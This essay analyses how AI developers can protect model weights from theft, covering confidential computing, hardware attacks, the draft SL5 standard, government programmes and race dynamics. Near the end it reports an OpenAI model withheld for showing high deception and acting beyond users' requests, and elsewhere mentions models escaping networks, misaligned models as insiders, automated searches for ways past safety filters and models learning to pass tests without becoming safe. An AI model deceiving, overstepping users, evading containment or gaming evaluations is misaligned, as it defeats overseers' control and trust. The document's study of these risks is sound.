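Speed was once a serious objection to confidential computing. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested Nvidia's H100 chip while it repeatedly loaded different models. The chip handled 45 to 70 percent more work with the protection off, so the protection reduced its output by roughly 30 to 40 percent. The test was demanding because every newly loaded model had to pass through encryption.

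Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, does much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of only 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in good results. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) supports the main point, finding that the chip's own calculations run at almost normal speed and that the losses come from the link to the rest of the computer, where data transfers have to wait for one another. Better software can avoid much of that waiting, so speed alone is no longer a good reason for a company to reject confidential computing.

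Physical access is the larger weakness. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from a server through a device attached to its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a change to the processor can fix. Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail by repeating that its product's protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

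This undermines much of the technology's appeal. As the university page on *TEE.fail* explains, confidential computing is supposed to let people use remote computers without trusting whoever runs them, and a technician at a cloud company is the sort of person who has physical access. *TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are more resistant, so for now a developer has to trust the guards and staff.

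The AI chip's security also depends on the computer around it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, reports that protected software on the main processor holds all the sensitive code and data before passing it to the AI chip, and fully controls the chip's configuration. If the main processor's protection fails, the AI chip's protection may fail too. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can independently block access from the rest of the machine. A research design called Ascend-CC does this, but Nvidia's Blackwell does not.

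### Tamper-resistant hardware and supply-chain checks

Even with better memory encryption, the weights would be unencrypted at some point inside the chip, because it has to compute on the actual numbers. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for physical protection around the processing cores and memory, with sensors that detect tampering and, if necessary, erase the secrets. It also calls for encryption on the cables between AI chips, and shielding around the racks and rooms to contain electromagnetic signals.

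Makers of bank security modules have long used similar methods, but those modules rarely need repair. A data centre has thousands of hot, expensive chips that technicians replace all the time. A tamper sensor set off by maintenance could erase the keys in the middle of a training run. Someone will have to show that tamper protection can work at this scale without constant interruptions, since the draft standard contains requirements but no test results.

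Tamper protection also comes too late if an attacker altered the chip before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a flaw added during manufacturing could let an attacker bypass every other safeguard. They want developers to test a sample of incoming chips, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned software and block access to their memory. Critical components should also undergo X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests. Where two buildings exchange encrypted data, the draft calls for two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that compromising one supplier would not be enough to expose the data.

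Testing a random sample of chips is a good way to find a fault that affects all of them, but it can easily miss tampering with only a few. If an attacker has altered 10 chips out of 10,000 and the developer examines 100 at random, the developer has only about a 10 percent chance of picking one of the altered chips, and the examination might still miss the alteration. Spreading the weights across many chips reduces how much of them a single altered chip can access, but that chip could also interfere with the machines around it. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme provides secure manufacturing, but private companies can generally use it only when they work on government contracts.

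Chip makers have to build most of these features into a design from the start, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a customer cannot influence a manufacturer's plans afterwards.

### Small software that engineers can prove correct

Attestation shows which program is running, but an approved program may still have a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing very little software near the weights. ASL-3 includes a list of programs that may run on employees' computers. The draft SL5 standard is much stricter about its weight enclaves, where only tested and signed software may run and nobody may type in code and run it on the spot. Researchers, and AI models doing research, would test new code elsewhere on the isolated network, where it has no direct access to the weights.

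If the remaining software is small enough, engineers can formally verify it, which means writing down exactly what the program must do and proving mathematically that it always does so. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every case, including those that testers didn't think of.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 11 person-years, not counting work on general tools. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years. AI models that write machine-checked proofs should greatly reduce this work, but nobody will soon verify all of a leading AI company's software.

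A developer could start by formally verifying only the few programs on which the other defences depend: those that count outgoing data, release decryption keys and check signatures on new software. For the first, engineers might prove that no more than a fixed number of bits can leave in a day, whatever the machines inside do. This requirement is a good candidate for proof because it is short and clear.

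It is much harder to state what the software that runs the model must never do. Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker might get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted. They suggest allowing only a few large, fixed operations that engineers have verified separately and in combination, though this would complicate development. Researchers also change this software constantly, and any change may invalidate a proof. Even a valid proof assumes that the hardware works as described, so it offers no protection against a chip that someone has altered.

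### Access that needs two people and never exposes a full copy

These measures don't help if one employee can approve a transfer alone. Anthropic requires a second person's approval for access to the weights, but its ASL-3 standard doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 report defines these insiders as people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and a two-person rule is meant to restrain the same people.

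A rule is stronger if nobody is technically able to break it alone. The draft SL5 standard suggests splitting cryptographic keys between people. In the simplest version, the developer encrypts the weights and divides the key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything by itself. Two custodians enter their parts into a secure device, which combines them and sends the key directly to an approved chip. Neither custodian sees the whole key or the weights. Other versions require, for example, any three of five custodians, so that work can continue when someone is ill.

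This prevents theft by one dishonest custodian but not by two, and a hacker who takes over both custodians' computers may not need help from either. If a company asks for a second approval hundreds of times a day, the second person will also soon stop reading the requests. The rule works best for rare actions such as moving a full copy, so everyday research needs a route that doesn't involve a full copy.

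One such route is an interface that lets staff use a model without opening its file, which RAND already suggests at SL3. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* listed a trial of this interface for all internal research and training as a candidate "moonshot" security project, along with a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. The company instead chose the verification prototype and a mock-up of a highly secure research environment.

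The mock-up comes closest to testing how researchers would work under such rules. In May, Anthropic postponed the mock-up's first phase, due that month, to September so that staff could work on more basic security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity fell. It had done little on the matching physical protections, but planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. Publishing the measured productivity loss would help settle the argument over how burdensome SL5 is.

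Some research, such as work on how a model's weights produce its behaviour, will never be possible through a narrow interface. Under the draft standard, researchers would run this analysis inside the enclave and take out only the conclusions. Each new analysis program would first have to be written, tested and signed, so an experiment that would otherwise take an afternoon could take a week. Tools that test and approve these programs quickly might do more to get SL5 adopted than another layer of encryption, because they would remove one of the main reasons for refusing it.

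### What each line still needs

More research would help some lines more than others. A developer can install stricter data limits and two-person controls with existing methods, and mostly needs time to rebuild its tools around them. For chips, the ideas are fairly clear but the design cycle is long, so an early order to a manufacturer would help more than another paper. New ideas matter most for slow leaks through a public service and for proving properties of software that changes every week. The security levels in the table are approximate because RAND did not consider all these methods in their current form when it made its 2024 scale.

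| Line of research | Maturity in late 2026 | Security level it serves | What is mainly lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Preliminary use at Anthropic; very low hardware caps only in a draft standard | SL4 and SL5 | Time to rearrange data flows and install hardware |
| Compressing outputs | Laboratory experiments; moderate compression looks practical | SL4 | Time for moderate compression, a new idea for extreme compression |
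| Output verification | Prototype on Anthropic's live service; published tests on small and medium models | SL4, and a basis for SL5 | A new idea for catching very slow leaks |
| Confidential computing | On sale, with a small loss of speed when well configured | SL4 | Time for new chips that resist physical attack |
| Tamper resistance and supply-chain checks | Established for small devices, unproven for AI data centres | SL5 | Time and money, starting with chip design |
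| Formally verified software | Proven for small programs, far from covering all the software around the weights | SL4 and SL5 | Money for key programs, a new idea for fast-changing code |
| Two-person approval and split keys | Approval in use at Anthropic; split keys well understood | SL3 and above | Time and money to apply them everywhere |
| Research without a full copy | Early prototypes | SL4 and SL5 | Time to rebuild research tools, and a measured cost |

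## Programmes to have security ready before it is needed

Some parts of strong security take years, such as designing a chip or constructing a shielded building, while others take days, such as disconnecting a network. A developer can do the slow parts early and leave the rest until a model requires them. Supporters call this approach *optionality*, because the developer pays now for the option of reaching a high security level quickly but does not yet have to work under its restrictions.

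### Preparing without switching on

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this kind of preparation does not itself slow AI progress. Most of the lost productivity comes later, once the restrictions apply.

Suppose that working under SL5 slows a developer's research by a fifth. If the developer adopts SL5 two years before it has a dangerous model, it loses nearly five months of progress, which is most of a six-month lead. If it prepares in advance but works under SL5 only for the last six months, it loses about five weeks. Delaying adoption this way saves time more than money, because the developer pays for the buildings, chips and background checks either way.

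Preparation also makes waiting more realistic. Rosen and Covino estimate in *After Mythos* that China's AI industry is seven or eight months behind the leading US developers. A developer that could activate its security in six months could wait that long and just keep its lead, whereas one that began a 30-month build on reaching the threshold would fall far behind. Even six months could be too long if a US competitor were closer.

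The option to switch on tighter security only helps if the developer knows when to use it. If activation takes six months, the developer has to decide six months before the dangerous capability arrives, or it will have a security gap. Anthropic had much less notice than that in autumn 2026, when it declared its automated research threshold met 15 days after designating no current model as past it. A developer can allow for short notice by activating the security at an earlier warning sign. Some warnings will be false alarms, but in the example above, a six-month false alarm loses the developer only about five weeks of progress.

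If spies have already copied a model's weights from an ordinary network, moving the original to a secure one achieves little. A developer should therefore activate its security measures before it trains a dangerous model, rather than after it has tested the finished one.

### The draft SL5 standard

The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed plan for this approach. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025 and draws on about 100 technical contributors from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

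The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and to let a developer activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, puts the activation time at three to six months.

The standard is meant to withstand OC5, RAND's strongest class of attacker, and is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would gain more from using its best model for its own research than from selling access to it. The argument matters because they want to disconnect the model from the internet completely, and few companies would do that to their main product.

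The argument is plausible, but a company that has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power may still need revenue from customers. It could serve them a weaker model outside the secure network, provided that competitors did not offer something much better.

Besides model weights, the draft covers research methods, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which a rival could use for distillation). Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures designed specifically for one.

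The draft contains 43 controls in ten families. They come from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST that high-security organisations already use, and the draft adds instructions for AI companies.

| Family | Controls | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data, encryption |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Checks on suppliers, hardware inspection, tamper resistance |
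| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security terms in contracts, testing by suppliers |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Malicious data, signed software |
| Access control | 4 | Two-person approval, screening of incoming data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entry to secure areas, stray electromagnetic signals |
| Personnel security | 3 | Risk ratings for jobs, background checks, staff agreements |
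| Configuration management | 1 | A list of permitted software |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Proof of each AI chip's identity |
| Program management | 1 | A programme against insider threats |

A developer could implement all 43 measures and still be well short of SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues deliberately left out most ordinary security measures, which existing government standards cover. They began with the buildings, hardware and staff that a company has to plan years ahead. The building rules, for example, come from the US intelligence community's specifications for rooms that hold its secrets. They ban wireless devices and almost all windows, and call for shielding, built in from the start where possible. Data centres that developers are building now will probably still be in use in 2029, so leaving out the shielding today could make SL5 much harder to reach then.

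Starting early does not solve every problem. Three of the four access controls deal with outside data, which the developer must hold in a separate area until it has screened the data for hidden attacks on its models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker and that a full solution needs research breakthroughs.

The target dates look late compared with forecasts of AI progress. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's suggestion in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Even a developer ready in January 2028 would be a year behind the earlier end of Amodei's range. Anthropic has since declared its own threshold met, though that threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which is less demanding than full automation.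 The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks SL5 will probably come too late for automated AI research if developers continue on their current path.

If RAND's five-year estimate is right, developers that only began now would finish two to three years after the task force's target, though that would still be much better than not preparing at all.

### Three controls in practice

One control is the hardware cap on data leaving the enclaves that hold the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number, because the right limit depends on the size of the model, but they require the developer to test whether data can get out. They suggest that the developer could stay within the cap by removing the model's written reasoning and sending out only its conclusions, or by having the model plan an experiment that weaker models carry out elsewhere.

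If a developer limited outgoing data to 3,200 bits per second, stealing a heavily compressed one-terabyte model would take five years. A megabyte of reasoning would take about 42 minutes to leave the network, and a 3,000-character plan would take less than eight seconds. The developer has to prepare for such a limit early because all the machines that use the weights directly must be in one building, unless it keeps separate copies at other sites.

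Another control requires the developer to write security features into its contracts for AI chips before the manufacturer finishes the design. If a new chip took three years from early design to delivery, a developer that asked for these features in January 2027 would get the chip in January 2030, after the task force's target. The authors cannot yet say whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The control also requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A developer can order racks without waiting for a new chip, so the chips are more likely to determine when the control is ready.

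The physical access control would probably cause the most disruption. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest level may enter a secure area unescorted. Everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level, needs a constant escort from the highest level. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. Every computer on the SL5 network must be in a secure area, including those in research offices, so the control affects far more people than the guards and technicians at a data centre.

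A developer with 300 researchers on that network would have to either escort them or clear them all to the top level, which is meant for custodians of the weights. At one escort for every five researchers, it would need 60 escorts. If it cleared everyone instead, it would have to repeat the checks every 13 months, or about 23 checks a month, so a company has to keep paying for this part of its readiness even before it switches SL5 on.

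Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against a top intelligence service, and say that companies may need government help. They also have the developer's own security chief certify the buildings, but ask whether this would provide meaningful assurance. This certification would do little to convince a rival that suspects the developer of cutting corners.

### Proposals for government-backed facilities

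Nevo wants the US government to lead a national sprint towards SL5. The White House National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work, which Nevo divides into five areas. Many of the tasks would go to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency; CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing; and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

| Area | Main tasks | Agencies |
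|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code, rewrite insecure parts, make formal verification easier to use | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology, develop secure AI components, map suppliers | DARPA, National Science Foundation, CISA or CAISI, Commerce Department |
| Staff | Improve screening and access controls, protect employees from threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
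| Facilities | Study feasibility, build pilot sites, then build full-scale data centres | CAISI, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments |
| Operations | Attack AI systems in quarterly exercises, share intelligence on threats | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA, other intelligence agencies |

The quarterly exercises would test the developer's security realistically, which hired specialists cannot do. Government attackers could use secret software flaws and start with an employee's password. The developer would then have to fix any critical weaknesses quickly.

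As well as testing designs, the pilot sites could house a model whose danger became clear only after training, giving its developer somewhere to move the weights at short notice. But a small site could serve few users. A developer might also hesitate to put its most valuable asset in a government building, and Nevo wants the government to own at least the full-scale centres, with private partners helping to run them.

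Nevo gives only one cost figure, tens of billions of dollars for the full-scale data centres, which is large for a government programme but not for the AI industry. In eleven months, Anthropic reportedly signed computing contracts worth up to $517 billion. If the centres cost $30 billion, they would cost about 6 percent of that amount.

If the two- to three-year sprint had started in 2025, it could have finished in 2027 or 2028, about when OpenAI and Amodei expected AI to automate research. If it starts in January 2027, it will finish in 2029 or 2030. Nevo points out that each task is worth doing even without the others, so the government could begin with the pilots without waiting for agreement on the whole programme.

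Rosen and Christopher Covino propose a smaller programme in a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Rosen is the former National Security Council official who criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's security in December. He and Covino want the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and CAISI to work with industry on a small-scale secure inference pilot. The pilot would run a finished model under advanced security measures to find out whether they are feasible and what they cost. The same agencies would speed up standards for secure AI data centres, and the NSA would extend to AI developers the help it already gives with detecting attacks.

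The pilot has no date or budget, but it could be the most useful of these proposals in the short term, because companies and their critics are arguing about the cost of SL5 without good figures. A small trial of running models could supply some of those figures before anyone commits tens of billions of dollars. It would provide much less information about the cost of training a model under the same restrictions.

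There is no public sign that the government has funded either the sprint or the pilot, but the task force has begun work. According to Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart*, it is writing standards, building prototypes and advising AI companies, aiming to protect them against state attacks by 2028.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has not waited for a government programme. In its roadmap, Anthropic sets public deadlines for safety work, partly to push its own departments to cooperate. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it has failed to carry it out. Anthropic also keeps an archive of old goals, so outsiders can see when a deadline has moved. These goals bear most directly on security:

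| Goal | Target date | Progress by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot: first phase of a mock-up of highly secure research | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Moonshot: prototype that verifies which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Automated search for ways past the biological-weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
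| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with data-centre and platform security added |

Anthropic assigned these grades itself. Its employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full roadmap, which makes exaggeration harder, but the public sees a redacted version.

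The grade for the mock-up seems somewhat generous. The first phase was supposed to produce a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic reports that it has inventoried the controls and begun to install them, but it has not published the costs or timelines, which other developers could use to plan their own security.

Anthropic finished the automated search almost three months early. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best human attempt from Anthropic's competitions to defeat its filters. The system took a day or two, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. The search protects against misuse, not theft, but the result suggests that developers can get ahead of schedule on work that AI can do. AI helps less with guards and shielded buildings, which the SL5 task force wants companies to start on first and which Anthropic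 put off in its mock-up. In February, Anthropic considered a trial of continuous background checks for staff in high-risk jobs, another slow task, but did not choose it as a moonshot.

The roadmap's dates do not fit Anthropic's own forecast well. The company thought its AI might automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad list of security improvements is not due until July 2027, nearly eight months after Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

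Anthropic's moonshots were meant to prepare for the strongest attackers, and the company removed them from its list of dated goals in October because it considered them complete. Its plan to run models in isolated environments has no deadline, which is a weakness because Anthropic has found that public deadlines help it finish large projects.

### What the US government asks

The US government mostly relies on voluntary measures. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and ruled out mandatory licences before deployment.

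The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.

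As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers requires a company to protect its weights from theft. The accord mainly addresses what a model might do, including breaking out of a company's network, whereas weight security is mainly about stopping people from breaking in. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data help with both, but a company could satisfy the accord with security far below SL4.

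*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

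These dates are early enough under any forecast, but only because the tasks are small. A company can hire an auditor within weeks, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

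The accord could still help with weight security if the companies included it in their roadmaps and let the auditors inspect it. That would answer some of the questions that the December reviews left open. Nvidia's signature is useful too, because the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the draft SL5 standard depends on chip makers' cooperation.

The government may be asking for more in private. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its approach as "ad-hoc".

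Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add binding rules on containing models to a major AI bill. Such rules could require some of the same network controls as weight security, even if their purpose was to stop a model from escaping.

Congress could also authorise money for secure facilities through the annual defence bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a House bill, covers the Defense Department, the Energy Department's national security work and the intelligence agencies. Nevo wants the two departments to build the pilot sites and the intelligence agencies to help test developers' defences, so a single bill could authorise most of the money for the sites and the testing.

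## Whether better security would reduce the pressure to race

Much of the case for preparing SL5 early rests on Painter's claim that a developer with its security ready is under less pressure to break its commitments. Whether he is right depends on how close the rivals are, how else they can catch up and which other safeguards are missing.

### A lead that a thief can take

A developer can wait only as long as its lead lasts, and theft can end a lead suddenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a model that can automate 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the developer could use it to train a much better model in four months, then use that model to train a vastly superhuman one in another four. A rival with a fifth of the computing power then steals the first model. If speed depended only on computing power, the rival would need 40 months for the same two steps, and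 the developer could safely delay. But nobody knows how long the steps will take. If the developer thinks the rival might finish in as little as five months, it can't risk any delay, because it needs eight months itself.

If the weights are secure, the rival first has to build a similar model of its own, which takes at least 12 months. The developer then has at least 17 months to do eight months of work. It could devote just over half of its computing power to safety research, or spend nine months negotiating with the rival.

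The timing of the security matters as much as its strength. A company might build a model that can speed up research, because it is a good product, but secure it weakly, and a foreign state might copy it at once. The company's government would then probably insist on strict security. That would protect later models, but the foreign state would already be able to speed up its research with the copied one, so the government would feel it had to race. If the same security had been in place a year earlier, the government would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

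A lack of security may not cause the pause that some people hope for, in which a developer has to stop and install it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met without having SL4, and delayed its next training run by only about six weeks. A pause is also more useful once a developer has a model good enough to help with safety research. A developer that stops earlier to build its security has less of its lead left to use then.

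Security protects a lead only against rivals that would otherwise steal the model. A competitor in the same country risks prosecution for stealing it, and may be only weeks behind anyway. SL5 would do almost nothing to extend a developer's lead over such a competitor.

The developer also has to use its lead to work on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His company's six-week training delay, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, shows some willingness to do this. But six weeks is less than a fifth of the seven- or eight-month lead that Rosen and Covino think US developers have over China's.

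### Secure weights can raise the stakes

Better security could also increase the pressure to race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, coming first is less of an advantage over coming second. Secure weights let the winner keep its advantage for longer, which gives both sides more reason to race.

Secrecy adds to the fear of falling behind, because a government that can neither steal nor inspect its rival's best model has to guess how good it is. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is far ahead, and that this would be disastrous, it will invest more to be safe. The rival will notice and do the same, even if the two were level all along. Countries that can count each other's nuclear weapons are less likely to escalate in this way, and some people conclude that it might be safest for the major powers to have access to each other's AI models.

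In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks why a lead in AI models should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. If those strengths still matter, a country that falls behind in AI has less to fear, and securing model weights will do less to intensify the race. A protected lead will look very threatening to the country without one if AI makes those other strengths irrelevant.

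The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Inspecting a rival's warheads does not give a country more weapons, but a government that steals a rival's model can use it, including to build a better one. A lead in AI could also keep growing, whereas extra warheads add little advantage once a country has thousands.

A developer could let a rival government question its best model without handing over the weights, but it would be hard to prove that the model is the developer's best and is answering to the best of its ability. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an answer might eventually help with part of this, although it cannot show that the developer has no stronger model.

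The arguments for and against can be combined. The cost of waiting is the amount by which waiting raises the chance of losing, multiplied by how much worse losing is than winning. Security can lower the first number while raising the second. The values here are invented:

| Position | Weights | Added chance of losing | Stakes | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Exposed | 60% | 10 | 6 |
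| Clear lead | Secure | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| No lead | Exposed | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| No lead | Secure | 60% | 40 | 24 |

Better security makes waiting safer for a developer with a clear lead, even though the stakes are four times as high. It also raises the stakes for a developer level with its rival, but doesn't make waiting safer, because the rival can win without stealing anything. Painter's claim is therefore most convincing when one side is well ahead and both sides know it.

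This roughly describes the position of US developers relative to Chinese ones, but not relative to each other. Security probably does little to raise the stakes among US developers, because they were not relying on theft to catch up with one another.

There is little sign that fear of theft holds companies back today. Anthropic admits that it cannot stop sophisticated state attackers, yet it has reportedly committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. A company can earn a lot from a model before anyone copies it. A government deciding whether to fund a national AI programme might care much more about keeping the result to itself, so the argument that security encourages racing is stronger for states.

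### How rivals catch up without stealing weights

Even perfect weight security would not stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. They say the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on access from China, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one.

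The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it significantly shortens development. Their list of models casts some doubt on this in DeepSeek's case. They include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 first appeared, so GPT-5's answers can only have helped with later versions.

The defences that protect weights do not help much against distillation. Ten billion tokens are about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly an hour's output for a service that sends its customers a terabyte a day. A check that each answer came from the model would find nothing wrong, because the answers are genuine. The agencies instead recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and share information about them. They also suggest subtly altering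 the answers sent to suspected distillers. That would make the data less useful, but customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

A developer can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by keeping it internal, but it then gives up the revenue from selling access. Stealing the weights is then one of the few ways left for a rival to get the model's abilities, so weight security matters more for an internal model than for one on public sale.

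A rival could also narrow the gap by stealing research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power as the developer to get the same result. If it also has only a quarter of the developer's computing power, it has a sixteenth of the developer's effective capacity. Stealing the methods would raise that to a quarter without any new chips.

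These methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so they can't be secured in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could get them. Their experts considered it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to spy through people or exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each employee knows only what their work requires. At the higher levels, this would probably disrupt research more than weight security does, because it restricts what colleagues can tell each other every day.

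Securing the weights still helps somewhat, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. But a company that secured its weights to SL5 and let its researchers talk freely at conferences would give away much of its lead.

Finally, some developers publish their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. AISI more recently estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. Publication is also hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

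Distillation can transfer some of a closed model's abilities to open-weight models. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. AISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, roughly matched Mythos 5 at hacking. This does not show how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude, since Moonshot had its own researchers and other data. But some of a closed model's abilities may well have reached the public within months, without anyone stealing its weights.

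### What a year of protection is worth

If rivals will have an equally good model within a year, a developer does not need to protect its current model for much longer than that. This makes some of the engineering easier. A cap of about 16,000 bits per second on outgoing data would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by a year, even if it were heavily compressed, and would give researchers five times as much capacity as a cap designed to delay theft by five years.

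The developer has to repeat this protection for every new model, since the newest is usually the most dangerous. A year's delay gives companies time to fix the software flaws that a model can find and governments time to prepare for other kinds of misuse. Even a few months can matter, because a group that wants instructions for a biological weapon may need a stolen model only briefly and can keep the instructions after it loses the model.

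A one-year lead is a larger advantage when AI progress is faster. By Anthropic's figures, a rival a year behind normally has a ninth of the developer's effective computing power, but only one eighty-first if AI doubles the pace of progress. Stealing the developer's model could eliminate much of that difference, at least for a rival with enough chips to use it.

However, security cannot lengthen a lead. A developer whose rivals would catch up in seven months anyway can wait at most seven months, no matter how well it guards its weights. If its security is already in place, it can spend all seven on alignment or negotiation.

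### Security may not be the last safeguard to arrive

A developer that needs several safeguards has to wait for the slowest. If security will be 18 months late and good evidence that the model is safe will be 24 months late, finishing security a year sooner does not shorten the wait.

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems that better weight security could not have fixed. The company had described the model as state-of-the-art in areas including software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and had planned to release it in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

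OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The alignment problem seems to have delayed OpenAI's next release by a month or two, much less than the years it may take to reach SL4 or SL5. But a developer can improve a model's test results quickly without knowing whether it has solved the underlying problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests.

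METR raised a similar doubt about Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the company's July models probably posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

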